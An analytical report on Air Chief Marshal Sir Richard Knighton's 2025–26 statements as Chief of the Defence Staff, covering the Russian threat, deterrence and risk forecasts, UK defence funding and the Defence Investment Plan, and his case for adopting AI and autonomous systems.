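# Sir Richard Knighton's speeches as Chief of the Defence Staff: Russia, national readiness and military AI

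## Who is Knighton, and how dangerous does he say Russia is?

Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton has been Chief of the Defence Staff (CDS), the professional head of the British armed forces, since September 2025. According to the government's page on the post, *Chief of the Defence Staff*, he is the principal military adviser to the Defence Secretary and the government, commands current operations, and helps set defence strategy "subject to ministers' direction". He can press for more money or a quicker build-up, but ministers decide on both.

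Knighton, born in 1969, is an engineer. He joined the Royal Air Force (RAF) in 1988 as a university cadet, studied engineering at Cambridge, and spent his early career working on Nimrod, Tornado and Harrier aircraft. Much of his later work was in planning, and from 2018 to 2022 he was deputy chief of the defence staff for finance and military capability. He ran the RAF as Chief of the Air Staff from June 2023 to August 2025 and was the first person in that job who was not a military pilot.

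Shortly before Knighton became CDS, the government published the Strategic Defence Review (SDR), its 2025 assessment of the threats to the UK and the forces it needs to meet them. He calls the SDR his orders. The Prime Minister and other NATO leaders had also promised to spend 5% of GDP on defence and security by 2035. *Chief of the Defence Staff speech* (Knighton, 2025) is the text of his first annual lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. In it he named three priorities: readiness (training, stockpiles and speed of response), people (recruitment, retention and leadership) and transformation (how the forces adopt new technology and change the way they fight).

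His main public statements as CDS are:

- September 2025: speech at DSEI, the London arms fair
- 15 December 2025: RUSI annual lecture
- 5 June 2026: interview on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme
- June 2026: speech on AI at London Tech Week
- 24 June 2026: closing keynote at RUSI's Land Warfare Conference
- November 2026: interview with the *Financial Times*

Knighton has also given evidence to Parliament. No 2026 RUSI annual lecture appears to have taken place by late November, but one may still follow. Knighton gave his previous lecture in mid-December, and his predecessor, Admiral Sir Tony Radakin, gave his last on 4 December 2024.

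### What he means by deterrence

Knighton says the aim of all this is to avoid war through deterrence. Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack, and there are two standard ways to do it. Deterrence by denial convinces the adversary that an attack would fail. Deterrence by cost imposition convinces it that it would lose more than it gained, even if the attack succeeded.

Knighton used both in his June 2026 keynote. He asked for forces that can "demonstrably deny our adversaries the opportunity to achieve their aim" and that can "impose sufficient costs on the enemy to change its behaviour" (RUSI, *Chief of the Defence Staff's Closing Keynote at Land Warfare Conference 2026*, 2026). The word "demonstrably" matters because a capability can deter an adversary only if the adversary knows about it and believes in it.

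If Russia tried to seize a strip of Estonia, denial would require enough troops and weapons nearby to stop the seizure or reverse it quickly. Cost imposition could work from further away, through strikes, sanctions or the nuclear threat, but it depends on Moscow believing that the allies would follow through.

### Capability and intent

Knighton starts the RUSI lecture with a complaint he attributes to his wife, that military men always say the world is getting more dangerous. Friends and family tell him that Russia isn't really going to invade. He wanted to offer "a more sophisticated explanation of the risks we face", and based it on a formula from his military education, that "threat is a combination of capability and intent".

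Knighton said Russia's armed forces number more than 1.1 million and now have a great deal of combat experience. He put military spending at over 7% of GDP and around 40% of government spending, and said the sum had more than doubled in a decade. The head of Ukraine's armed forces, Oleksandr Syrskyi, had talked to him about the growing skill of Russia's junior commanders and Ukraine's shrinking lead in drones. Knighton also listed new Russian weapons, including nuclear-armed torpedoes and nuclear-powered cruise missiles. He said Russia was already acting against the UK through cyber-attacks, sabotage and the surveying of undersea cables by the ship *Yantar*.

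The percentages measure how much effort Russia is making, not how it would fare against NATO. Much of that effort is going into Ukraine, where Knighton himself judges the campaign a strategic failure so far. A year earlier, Radakin (2024) said in *Chief of the Defence Staff RUSI Lecture 2024* that NATO spends more on defence than Russia and China combined and has "enormous overmatch with Russia in every domain except nuclear". Knighton left that out. His point about learning still holds, though, because an army can improve while losing men.

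The evidence on intent is weaker. Knighton cited the invasion of Ukraine, Russia's record of targeting neighbours and civilians, and its leaders' stated hostility to NATO, including former president Dmitry Medvedev's hope for "the disappearance of Ukraine and the disappearance of NATO". The invasion shows that Moscow will use force against a neighbour outside NATO, but not whether it would attack NATO itself. A government that wants NATO to disappear might prefer to divide it without fighting it. *US think tank war games Putin death, invasion of NATO state* (Cook, 2026) reports that Russia denies having any plan to attack. Russia also denied planning to invade Ukraine in the weeks before it did so.

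Officials and analysts who have tried to date the danger have the same difficulty. They evidently find it much easier to say when Russia could attack than when it might want to. The Belfer Center's *Would Russia Attack NATO and If So, When?* collects predictions and sorts them by whether they concern capability or intent. For capability, forecasters named 2028, 2029 and 2030 most often, 35 times in total. For intent, they named 2027 and 2028 most often, five times each.

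### The trend and the odds

Knighton said that nobody can state the absolute risk from Russia with confidence, and that simple yes-or-no answers produce either panic or complacency. "What really matters is the trend", he said, and he thinks it is clearly getting worse.

This is reasonable, since one can often tell that a risk is rising without being able to measure it. But the right amount to spend depends on how large the risk is, not just on whether it is rising. A risk that doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% has the same trend as one that doubles from 5% to 10%, but few people would respond to them in the same way.

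Radakin had called the chance that Russia would invade the UK, or attack it directly on a significant scale, "remote". Knighton explained that this word still covers a risk of up to 5%, "and that only refers to the UK". He also cited a forecast from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, which put the chance of direct conflict between Russia and any NATO member before 2027 at 16%.

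The 5% and 16% figures are estimates of different events, so both could be right. The 5% ceiling is for a significant attack on one country, over a period that Knighton didn't specify. The 16% was for direct conflict involving any of NATO's 32 members over about twelve and a half months, and "direct conflict" may include a clash well short of invasion.

Knighton's account also differs from Radakin's original. Directly after his sentence about the UK, Radakin had added, "And that is the same for the whole of NATO." His "remote" judgement therefore covered the whole alliance, and a 5% ceiling for the alliance is much harder to reconcile with a 16% forecast. Knighton didn't explain the difference. The official assessment may have changed during 2025, or he may have been more careful than Radakin about what the analysts had concluded.

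Metaculus' forecast for *Will there be a direct conflict between Russia and any NATO member* (2024) rose from 7% in January 2025 to 14% in September 2025. By June 2026, what appears to be the same question, under a shorter title, stood at 5%, the most recent reading available. The question closes on 1 January 2027.

Some of the fall is due to time passing, since a forecast with a fixed deadline should drop as the deadline approaches and nothing happens. A rough correction is to assume that the risk is the same in every remaining month and calculate the monthly risk each forecast implies.

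| Date of forecast | Chance of conflict before 2027 | Months left (approx.) | Implied risk per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 7% | 23.5 | 0.3% |
| September 2025 | 14% | 15.5 | 1.0% |
| December 2025 (Knighton's figure) | 16% | 12.5 | 1.4% |
| June 2026 | 5% | 6.5 | 0.8% |

By this calculation, the forecasters' estimate of the monthly risk more than quadrupled in the year before the lecture, which supports Knighton's claim that the danger is rising better than the single 16% figure he quoted. The estimate then fell by roughly 40% over the next six months. These are the opinions of about a hundred volunteers and deserve limited weight, but anyone who cites the 2025 rise as evidence of growing danger should also count the 2026 fall. The same forecasters are more pessimistic about the longer term. In June 2026 they gave a 51% chance that Russia will attack a European NATO member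 before 2035, or about 8% a year.

### Whether deterrence costs less than war

Knighton argued in the lecture that the price of peace is rising but remains "far, far less than the cost of war". He noted that British defence spending rose from 2.9% of GDP in 1936 to 9% in 1939 and 52% in 1945, and that Britain finished repaying its wartime borrowing only in 2006.

The comparison skips a step. A country pays for deterrence every year, whether or not anyone was going to attack it, and pays for a war only if one comes. So the number to set against the extra spending is the cost of a war multiplied by the amount by which the spending lowers its probability:

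extra spending per year < (cut in the yearly risk of war) × (cost of the war)

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a war would cost the UK one year's GDP. Spending an extra 1% of GDP a year on defence would then pay for itself only if it cut the yearly risk of war by more than one percentage point, say from 3% to just under 2%. If the risk was only 1% to begin with, the spending would have to eliminate it just to break even. If the war would cost three years' GDP, a cut of a third of a point would be enough. Smaller losses would require much larger cuts in risk. Radakin put the cost of shielding British consumers from energy prices after the invasion of Ukraine at £75 billion, or roughly 3% of a year's GDP. If avoiding losses of that size were the only benefit, the extra 1% a year would have to cut the yearly risk by about 33 points.

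Knighton counted lives and misery as well as money. Including them means that a smaller reduction in risk would justify the spending, though people will disagree about how much smaller. He did not estimate how far a given sum reduces the risk, and the conclusion depends on that number more than on any other. He was open about this, saying of "how much is enough" that it is "almost impossible to answer that question, except in hindsight".

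Knighton's historical figures don't show whether higher defence spending deters war. Britain roughly tripled the share of GDP it spent on defence between 1936 and 1939, and the war came anyway. Knighton presumably thinks Britain rearmed too late, but the figures are also consistent with the view that some adversaries are very hard to deter, however much is spent.

### The charge of over-correction

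Radakin had called Russian sabotage and cyber-attacks "manageable" and told his audience that "we should not fret nor buckle". Knighton's tone a year later was darker, and many commentators focused on his talk of sons and daughters who might have to fight. Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, discussed this contrast four days after the lecture in Policy Exchange's *Has the rudder swung too far?* (2025). Stringer had thought Radakin too relaxed about NATO's readiness, and now asked whether Knighton had gone too far the other way.

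Stringer thought the charge of hyperbole was probably unfair, and the lecture supports that view. Knighton said that deterrence had been working for NATO, repeated that a direct attack on the UK was a remote possibility, and warned against bold timelines for a Russian invasion. Knighton and Radakin share nearly the same central assessment but differ on whether the public most needs to hear reassurance or warning.

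Stringer's other criticism is more serious. He wrote that the promised sophisticated explanation "never materialised" because Knighton described Russia's military economy in general and not how Moscow would use it against the UK. This is mostly right. Knighton did name particular dangers, such as cut cables and attacks on fragile infrastructure, but he did not say what a Russian campaign against Britain might look like, which parts of it the armed forces could currently stop, or whether people should worry more about the electricity grid or about missiles.

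Stringer also objected that Knighton ignored the new US National Security Strategy, published a week earlier, which Stringer considers the biggest upheaval to Britain's security arrangements since 1945. Knighton did mention "US security strategy" once, in a list of current events. The omission is serious because how far Europe can rely on American forces is central to deterring Russia. It may not have been Knighton's choice, however. Stringer notes that the government had put a "gagging order" on senior officers, and that outsiders can't know what Knighton was allowed to say.

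### The warnings of 2026

Knighton went further on 5 June 2026, when he told BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme that this was "the most dangerous period" of his 35 years in the forces and that Russia was "raising the stakes". Forces News' *CDS warns UK is experiencing the most dangerous period* (2026) has the fullest quotations from the interview. His career includes almost none of the Cold War, so he was comparing 2026 with three decades in which Britain's own territory was unusually safe.

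Knighton's claim about Russian aircraft drew the most attention. He said Russia's long-range bombers and patrol planes "will go well into our own airspace" and that "we've seen as many in 2026 as we saw in 2025". Some outlets took this literally. The News International's *UK enters 'most dangerous period I've known', says military chief* (2026) reported that the aircraft had crossed into UK airspace, and Defence Online (2026) wrote of "airspace incursions".

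The evidence suggests that Russian military aircraft have approached UK airspace but not entered it. George Allison, editor of the UK Defence Journal, checked the BBC's account and reports in *Russian military flights near UK rising, defence chief says* (2026) that the BBC understood Knighton to mean the High North, the region in and around the Arctic Circle. The Ministry of Defence has told Parliament that there have been "no unauthorised incursions by Russian military aircraft into UK sovereign airspace", in an undated answer that predates the interview (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Ministry of Defence*). When RAF fighters launched on 14 April 2026, the unidentified aircraft also stayed in international airspace throughout, according to the UK Defence Journal's *Typhoon jets launched as aircraft tracked near UK*. Nothing published since contradicts this, and Knighton's phrase was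 at best imprecise.

It is harder to check whether the flights have increased. If there were as many in about five months as in the previous twelve, the monthly rate more than doubled. The ministry withholds the number of approaches, so there is no public count to check this against. The closest public measure is how often the RAF launches the fighters it keeps on permanent alert, and those figures are flat. *British fighters scrambled six times against Russia in 2025* (Allison, 2026) lists launches on six days in 2025 and on three days in the first half of 2026. Despite the headline, these cover every cause, including airliners that have lost radio contact. In the 2025–26 financial year, only three of six launches were for Russian aircraft, according to Allison's *Typhoons launched six times on QRA last year*. The RAF doesn't launch for every Russian flight in the High North, so Knighton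 may well be right about the increase, but the public figures can't confirm it.

The evidence is firmer at sea. In April 2026 John Healey, then Defence Secretary, disclosed in *Defence Secretary No9 speech* (2026) that Russia had sent an attack submarine and two specialised deep-sea submarines into the Atlantic north of the UK, and that the UK and Norway had responded.

By November Knighton was saying that the threat was still growing. Dnevnik.ba's *Šef britanske vojske poziva Europu na buđenje* (2026) summarises a *Financial Times* interview in which he said that Britain lags behind allies closer to Russia in grasping the danger. He objected to the term "hybrid activity" as too mild for the assassinations, sabotage and cyber-attacks that he said the Russian state was carrying out in Europe and, to some extent, in the UK. He also addressed the subject that Stringer had found missing from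 the lecture, arguing that America's turn towards the Indo-Pacific began before Donald Trump and that Europe must take on more of its own defence whoever is president.

Lieutenant General Matthew Jones, the Chief of Defence Intelligence, broadly agrees, saying in *Chief of Defence Intelligence speech at Cambridge Intelligence Seminar* (2026) that the security environment is "definitely deteriorating". But he also judges that Moscow is not currently seeking a war with NATO, and worries more that Vladimir Putin could badly miscalculate, according to Sky News Arabia's *الاستخبارات البريطانية* (2026). This matters for the "intent" half of Knighton's formula, because Russia could start a war it doesn't want by misjudging what NATO would tolerate.

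The European arm of RAND, an American think tank, published a similar scenario in November 2026. As Cook describes it, Putin dies in early 2027, covert attacks on Europe multiply, and by 2030 NATO troops are fighting Russians after an armed seizure of part of Estonia. RAND calls this "one possible pathway" and not a prediction. Analysts told Cook that such a land grab would need only a small force, because its purpose would be to show that not all the allies would fight over a sliver of territory. Britain could be at war without Russia attacking the UK, since NATO's members have promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. The 5% ceiling Knighton quoted for an attack on the UK does not cover that case.

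## What does he ask of society and industry, and is it being paid for?

Knighton doesn't think the armed forces can deter Russia by themselves. In the RUSI lecture he took up the SDR's call for a "whole-of-society approach", which would make industry, education, infrastructure and the public part of the country's defence. While he was writing the speech, someone challenged him to say what this would mean for ordinary households, and he spends much of the lecture trying to answer. Whether the government is paying for it depends largely on the Defence Investment Plan (DIP), which sets out the spending and equipment meant to meet the SDR's aims. Ministers had promised the plan for autumn 2025 but published it on 30 June 2026.

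### What he asks of the public

Knighton first called for "more people being ready to fight for their country". He meant larger regular forces, and many more active reservists (part-time troops, most with civilian jobs) and cadets (members of the forces' youth organisations). Reservists bring skills the regular forces lack from high-tech industries and the professions. They also give families and workplaces a link to the military that most no longer have.

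Knighton told his RUSI audience that more people had joined the regular forces than left over the past year, for the first time in four years. The net gain was a few hundred, according to the transcript of his evidence to the House of Commons Defence Committee on 12 January 2026 (*The work of the Chief of Defence Staff*, 2026). The House of Lords Library still describes trained strength as declining over the longer term.

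The reserves are in worse shape. Fred Thomas, an MP who has served in both the regular forces and the reserves, read Knighton the top finding of a 2025 scrutiny report: "The Reserve lacks a clear and resourced sense of purpose". Knighton agreed that the reserves lacked the numbers and kit they should have. He also admitted that the forces have no effective way to track the strategic reserve, the former regulars whom the government could recall in a long war. By June he could say that a NATO exercise in 2027 would practise calling some of them up. The forces probably need to settle the reserves' purpose before they recruit, because it is hard to ask thousands more people to volunteer when the existing volunteers don't know what they would do in a war.

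He wanted schools and parents to steer young people towards the defence industry too, and announced that colleges in England could now apply to become one of five Defence Technical Excellence Colleges. These will get specialist status and extra funding to train people for defence jobs. The colleges are part of a £182 million skills package that also covers short courses, science and engineering schemes for school pupils, and a clearing system for apprentices and graduates. The Prime Minister's Office's *£15 billion new funding boost to transform Armed Forces* (2026) forecasts that the DIP will create nearly 60,000 extra jobs by the end of the decade, including those at suppliers. The skills package comes to about £3,000 per job. That might pay for a short course, but most of the cost of training an engineer will have to come from employers or ordinary education budgets.

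His third demand was that people who design infrastructure plan for attacks on it. He wanted the new electricity grid, for example, to withstand attack. A week before the lecture, the Royal Academy of Engineering, of which he is a fellow, and the National Engineering Policy Centre had published a report on Britain's ageing infrastructure. Knighton searched it for the word "defence" and found 37 uses, all about flood defences.

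Some of what protects a grid against floods, such as spare transformers and alternative routes for power, also protects it against missiles. But an attacker who knows that one site supplies a whole city will aim for it, so engineers have to ask which failure would do the most damage as well as which is most likely. The report had warned that the failure of a single node could have far-reaching effects.

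Government planning has similar gaps. In January Knighton told MPs that there was no complete plan for mobilising the National Health Service (NHS) in a major European war, although NHS hospitals would have to treat military casualties on that scale. There was no complete national defence plan either. Mike Martin, another MP on the committee, pointed out that NATO's founding treaty obliges members to maintain their capacity to resist attack, and that "plans are cheap". Knighton blamed three decades in which governments of all parties had given the matter low priority. The Cabinet Office was leading the work, and he expected more detail over the following year to 18 months.

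The passage that drew most attention came near the end of the lecture. Knighton said that sons and daughters, colleagues and veterans would each have a role: "To build. To serve. And if necessary, to fight." He added that "more families will know what sacrifice for our nation means". Many commentators reported this as a warning that sons and daughters might have to fight, leaving out the building and serving, and the "if necessary". He didn't call for conscription, though he noted that France and Germany were returning to forms of national service.

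Still, the commentators' darker reading had a basis in the lecture. Earlier in it, Knighton had cited General Fabien Mandon, his French counterpart, who had caused an uproar by saying that France was at risk if it was not ready to accept losing its children. Knighton said Mandon was right.

### A defence industry that can adapt

Knighton (2025) made the industrial part of the argument in *Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton speech at DSEI*, three months before the RUSI lecture. He argued that Britain would ideally deter a war by being able to win it quickly with its existing forces. If it failed to win quickly, it would need to keep fighting and adapt faster than the enemy. He therefore wanted to build credible forces now and, at the same time, an industry that could invent and mass-produce new weapons during a war.

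These aims compete for money. Forces that can win quickly need finished weapons, full stockpiles and trained crews. An industry that can adapt needs spare factory space and engineers with time to experiment, which look wasteful in peacetime. Knighton didn't say how he would divide the money between the two aims.

He was clearer about what had gone wrong. For 25 years, he said, the Ministry of Defence and its suppliers had pursued efficiency, added layers of assurance and "prioritised cost and perfection over time". Firm-price contracts were part of the problem. They commit a company to delivering a fixed specification for a fixed sum, which protects the taxpayer if costs rise. But if an enemy finds a way to jam the weapon, the ministry and the company have to renegotiate before anyone can change it.

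Knighton proposed several remedies:

- Open architectures. If the ministry makes sure that different companies' equipment can connect to the same system, a small firm can supply a better sensor or program without rebuilding the whole thing. He admitted that this "might be uncomfortable for the primes", the large contractors that lead big projects.
- Faster approvals, with time counted as something valuable.
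- Direct contact between industry and front-line users, and contracts that pay for solving a problem rather than meeting a detailed specification. At a factory he had visited in Ukraine, troops were on site demanding changes and testing the results.
- Bigger profits for companies that put their own money in. The government could not rely on what he called "the venture capital fairy".

The first and last of these conflict. A contractor that controls the only way to upgrade its equipment can count on years of follow-on work, and open architectures would take some of that work away. Knighton was asking such companies to invest more while making their future income less secure. Higher profits could compensate them, but the taxpayer would have to fund those profits, and he gave no figure.

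He also said he was surprised that shareholders weren't investing more to expand capacity. They had an obvious reason to wait, since the government had not yet told them what it would buy. In June 2026, with the DIP still unpublished, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee warned that the lack of a credible equipment plan was raising costs and damaging Britain's standing with its allies (Public Finance, *Military spending plan delays undermine credibility with allies, PAC warns*, 2026). Knighton acknowledged part of this in the RUSI lecture, saying that investors needed stable, long-term commitments.

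In his June 2026 keynote he set the Army four challenges, one of which was how a country at peace can adapt at wartime speed. MPs had already pressed him on this in January. Lincoln Jopp, who had visited Ukraine with the committee, said the Ukrainians had got their speed by cutting out every regulator, the whole defence ministry and all military command above brigade level. Jopp asked how a man who had risen through the British system could replace it.

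Knighton replied that he could give industry clear problems to solve this year or next, instead of precise requirements 20 years ahead, and that the ministry must accept some failures. He did not want to throw out every regulation, and said the difficulty was to create urgency without panic. Keeping some regulations is sensible, because a crewed aircraft, in which a fault can kill people, needs more checking than a cheap drone.

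Knighton has said that Britain can move fast, citing the scientists of the Second World War, the response to Covid, the effort against roadside bombs in Afghanistan and the supply of weapons to Ukraine. All four were responses to emergencies in which people were already dying, so they do not show that British institutions can move fast before an emergency, which is what he is asking for.

### What he conceded in January 2026

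The Ministry of Defence was already short of money when Knighton appeared before the House of Commons Defence Committee. Derek Twigg, a former defence minister, asked repeatedly whether the ministry could afford its existing programme and the SDR's additions. Knighton eventually said, "And the answer is no." He wouldn't discuss a reported shortfall of £28 billion, which he called speculation, but confirmed that the ministry was forecasting to spend more than its budget that year. He described this as normal and said the Treasury had provided extra money in previous years.

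He objected when Twigg called the consequence "cuts", and said ministers could also delay programmes, keep a smaller reserve for unexpected costs or lower their ambitions. But he confirmed that reducing programmes was an option.

The problem began with how the government ran the SDR. Outside reviewers wrote it, ministers accepted all 62 of its recommendations, and officials costed them in detail only afterwards. Jesse Norman, another committee member, objected that Lord Robertson, the lead reviewer, had told MPs that his team worked with the Treasury to avoid surprises. Knighton thought both accounts could be true. The reviewers may well have believed the total was broadly affordable even though nobody had priced each ship and helicopter.

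He also acknowledged that Britain could not meet everything NATO now asks of it until it spends 3.5% of GDP on the armed forces, which the government has promised to do by 2035. Norman concluded that Britain would be underprepared for a war before then. Knighton answered that Russia was tied down in Ukraine, and that the forces' job was to be as ready as they could be in the meantime.

### Why the Defence Secretary resigned

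John Healey resigned as Defence Secretary on 11 June 2026, citing funding. In his resignation letter to the Prime Minister, Sir Keir Starmer, he wrote that the proposed DIP "falls well short of what is required" (Kington, 2026, *UK defense secretary resigns in protest of government spending plan*). He wrote that it would raise defence spending to only 2.68% of GDP by 2030, up from the 2.6% already due in 2027. More would follow after 2030, but he thought the "imperative to speed up readiness to fight is in the first two years". He said he was having to make decisions that would reduce readiness and increase the risk to personnel on operations.

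Healey's resignation letter was a political document, written when Starmer was already facing calls to quit from within his own party, but Knighton supported its main claim five days later. He was giving evidence to the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee, published as an uncorrected transcript, *SDR implementation* (2026). He said his greatest concern was day-to-day funding, which pays for operations, exercises and training. Unless it rose, he said, "we will have to dial back" those activities. He stressed that ministers had not yet settled the matter.

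The explanation is the budget's split between day-to-day spending and capital (equipment and buildings). Knighton said the split was about 80:20 twenty years ago, is 60:40 now and, on current projections, would be 50:50 by the early 2030s. Most of the recent budget increases had gone to capital, while day-to-day costs had risen, with aviation fuel costing 88% more than a year before.

A rough calculation shows how a growing budget can still squeeze training. Knighton put the total for 2025–26 at about £62 billion, of which the 60% for day-to-day spending is £37 billion. The government plans to spend almost £80 billion a year by 2029. If half of that went to day-to-day spending, the amount would be £40 billion, about 8% more after four years. Inflation of 2% a year would cancel out that increase.

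Knighton gave one good argument against raising spending very quickly, which is that orders can exceed what factories can produce and simply push up prices. He said his German counterpart was facing this problem. It applies much less to training, because an army that has cancelled exercises can usually use extra money within months. Healey's emphasis on the first two years therefore makes most sense for the part of the budget that was under most pressure.

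### What the Defence Investment Plan pays for

Dan Jarvis replaced Healey and presented the DIP to MPs about two weeks after taking the job. In the *Defence Investment Plan oral statement*, he said the plan's central purpose was to give service personnel the kit and technology they need.

The government's headline figure was £298 billion over four years. This is roughly the entire defence budget, at an average of £74.5 billion a year, and only £15 billion of it (5%) is new money on top of previous plans. Spending will reach 2.7% of GDP, which to one decimal place is the same as the 2.68% that Healey rejected.

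Healey's resignation may still have gained the forces some money. Lord Robertson told Knighton that, according to press leaks, the version Healey rejected contained only £10 billion of new money. If so, the final plan added £5 billion, or about 0.04% of GDP a year. But Grosswald's *Britain's GBP 298 Billion Defence Investment Plan Cancels the Type 83* (2026) reports that the government still has to find £4.7 billion of the total, which is close to the amount added, though that may be a coincidence.

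Nuclear weapons and submarines take the largest share, more than £63 billion or about a fifth of the total. The Prime Minister's Office also lists more than £8 billion for a new fighter that Britain is developing with Japan and Italy, and over £5 billion for drones. Another £11 billion will go on munitions and weapons, and the government promises at least six new factories for explosives and propellants by 2030. That meets one of Knighton's main requests, since he counts stockpiles as part of readiness and the factories would help in a long war. The list has no separate figure for exercises, training or the reserves.

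To make room, the government cut or delayed other things. Forces News reports these changes:

- It dropped the Type 83 destroyer, which was to replace the Navy's Type 45s.
- The Army's Wildcat helicopters will start to retire early in 2027, and the oldest Chinooks will go as they fall due for maintenance.
- A planned narrowband satellite system, part of Skynet 6, will not go ahead, and the forces will keep the existing Skynet 5 for longer.
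- The ministry will cut the cost of its civil service workforce by at least 10% by 2030.

Grosswald adds the planned Type 32 frigate to the cancellations. Knighton had declined to call these cancellations cuts in January, though he had also said that the SDR expected some equipment to go. The ministry is counting on £10.7 billion of savings by 2030. If it achieved only half of that, the shortfall would equal more than a third of the new money.

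Some of the new money comes from other departments. Each must give up at least 1% of its capital budget, and ministers asked the transport and energy departments to give up more, according to Civil Service World's *Defence Investment Plan largely funded by reallocating departments’ capital budgets* (2026). Those two departments are responsible for railways and energy, and Knighton had wanted new railway signalling and power lines to be built with attack in mind. Taking money from them is an odd way to fund a whole-of-society approach, although the amounts are fairly small and private companies pay for much of the grid. It also doesn't obviously help with training, because Treasury rules don't normally let departments spend capital money on running costs.

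The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending for Parliament, reviewed the plan in November. Its report, *Affordability of the Defence Investment Plan*, is fairly positive. The NAO considers the plan a foundation for delivering the SDR, with better cost estimates than before. It attributes the delay to the government struggling to reconcile rising costs with the available budget, and finds that the ministry has not yet worked out how to handle future cost pressures.

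The plan runs to 2035–36 but is detailed only to 2029–30. This weakens it as a signal to industry, because a company deciding whether to build a factory needs to know about orders in the 2030s. Aviation Week's *UK Defense Plans Lack Detail After 2030, Auditors Warn* reports the NAO's warning of a "bow wave" of costs piling up in later years. The plan also assumes that spending rises to 3% of GDP in the next Parliament, which the present government can't guarantee. Reaching 3.5% would take roughly £24 billion a year on top of the £80 billion planned for 2029.

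### The Readiness Bill and the national conversation

Two of the SDR's promises to involve the wider country need comparatively little money. The first is a Readiness Bill. Knighton told MPs in January that it should let the government use private assets in a crisis and redirect factories to urgent work, as American law does. In the RUSI lecture he had also linked it to a duty on public bodies and private companies to consider resilience when they plan infrastructure. He had no date for the bill, but said ministers were determined to introduce it during this Parliament if they could find parliamentary time. Until such a law passes, he can only try to persuade the companies that own power stations and ports.

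The other promise was a "national conversation" about defence, which has started, though it is hard to say how many people are taking part. Knighton told the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee in June that 50% of the public wanted higher defence spending and 78% thought the country needed strong armed forces. Lord Grocott, a committee member, was wary of such polls and suspected that people would be just as positive about health or education. Neither figure measures what people would give up to pay for defence, the subject Knighton most wanted them to discuss.

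He was more convincing about practical steps. The Netherlands writes to every 17-year-old about the armed forces, and his Dutch counterpart credited the letters with a net gain of 5,000 personnel in under two years. It's hard to separate their effect from that of the war in Ukraine, but letters are cheap enough to be worth trying. Sweden sends households a booklet on coping with emergencies, from power cuts to armed attack. In January the MP Emma Lewell complained that Britain had nothing like it. Knighton planned to run war games in the summer with local resilience forums, which prepare each area for emergencies.

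Lewell also told him that an ordinary listener would have lost track of his explanation of the risk. He accepted this as a fair challenge and said that communicating with society was the politicians' job. Officers are in an awkward position to lead a public debate. Knighton told the same session that he had never felt gagged, but that he had to get his notes cleared for a talk to parliamentarians that evening.

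Senior officers have continued to speak publicly regardless. In October 2026 the head of the Army gave a speech about sacrifice, and Knighton's *Financial Times* interview followed in November.

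## How does he think AI and autonomous systems will strengthen deterrence?

Besides more money and recruits, which take years to arrive, Knighton wants the forces to fight better by adopting AI and autonomous systems, machines that sense, decide and act on some tasks without a person directing each step. In the RUSI lecture he gave the subject a few sentences near the end, although he admitted using ChatGPT and Copilot to study his predecessors' lectures. Six months later he devoted a whole speech to AI.

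He has said little about exactly how AI would deter Russia. He seems to think an adversary is less likely to attack forces that can find its units, decide what to do and strike before it reacts. That would be deterrence by denial, and it works only if AI makes British forces noticeably better at fighting.

### Cheap systems around expensive ones

In the lecture, Knighton called for a "high-low mix", a force that combines a few expensive crewed platforms with many cheaper autonomous ones. He expects the cheaper platforms to make the force more lethal and harder to destroy, and to be quicker to modify and to build in large numbers. An enemy facing one destroyer can concentrate on sinking it. If some of the destroyer's missiles and radars are on a dozen uncrewed boats, the enemy has to find and hit those too, and no crew die when a boat is sunk.

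He said UK Defence Innovation, the ministry's new body for developing technology, would spend over £140 million in its first year on uncrewed systems and defences against them. The government has since promised £5 billion for drones over four years, about nine times as much per year, though this covers buying equipment as well as developing it.

The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Investment Plan* (2026) aims to bring the first large autonomous vessels into service by 2030, including a prototype uncrewed missile platform. Forecasters most often name 2028 to 2030 as the period when Russia could attack NATO, so these vessels may come too late to deter an attack in those years. Small aerial drones are much quicker to field.

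Knighton's predecessor, Radakin, said in August 2025 that he worried about "drone-tastic" thinking, or expecting too much of drones, according to Breaking Defense's *Beware ‘drone-tastic’ thinking*. He praised Ukraine for largely neutralising Russia's Black Sea fleet with drones, but argued that armies would still need traditional platforms and still have to hold ground. He also said most drones in use were not very autonomous, since a person was flying them by video feed. Knighton's mix is consistent with this advice because it keeps the crewed platforms.

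### The argument for hurrying

Knighton (2026) made his full case in *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week*, delivered on 10 June to software engineers, founders and investors. He argued that war is a competition and that the side that adopts technology faster will win. He also said that AI models are improving so quickly that defence must revise its assumptions about their capabilities every six months.

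Knighton compared doubts about AI with early doubts about the internet. At Staff College in 2003, he watched two Army officers tell a room of 350 people that they preferred paper notebooks to digital ones because paper is still usable with a bullet in it. He told this as a joke at their expense, but their concern was reasonable, because a headquarters that plans with AI needs power, computers and data links, which an enemy will try to disable.

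One of two measures of progress that supported his case was a chart of AI "time horizons". A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI system can complete with a given success rate, often 50%. The chart shows that AI can complete longer and longer tasks, but Knighton described it as showing that the time AI takes to complete tasks is falling, and Computer Weekly's *AI Summit London* repeated this. In his next sentence he described the trend correctly, saying that the time horizon on cyber tasks was doubling every four or five months.

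At that rate it would grow five- to eightfold in a year. A system that can do an hour's work today could do most of a working day's work a year from now. For a headquarters, this matters more than doing the same task faster, because AI could take over whole pieces of staff work. But while a 50% success rate may be good enough for trying out ideas in a laboratory, it is far too low for choosing targets.

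His other measure was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by academics. Models scored about 9% when it came out in January 2025. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released the day before the speech, scored almost 60%. By his six-month rule, that figure is now due for an update. The scores show how fast models have improved, but the exam's questions have definite answers, whereas commanders usually have to act on incomplete information, some of which the enemy has planted.

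Knighton admitted that he secretly hoped the people who expect AI progress to slow down might be right. But he thinks existing models are already good enough to transform warfare and that the forces aren't using them enough. This is the strongest part of his argument, because if he is right about today's models, waiting to see how good AI becomes would be a mistake even if it hardly improved again.

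The claim that faster adopters win is harder to defend, and Knighton himself had cast doubt on it nine months earlier at DSEI, when he said of Ukraine that "incredible advances in technology" had "not proved decisive for either side". Both sides have adopted new technology quickly, and each has learned from the other. Knighton's statements are consistent if fast adoption is necessary to win a war but not sufficient. Britain would then have good reason to hurry, but should expect any lead over Russia to be brief.

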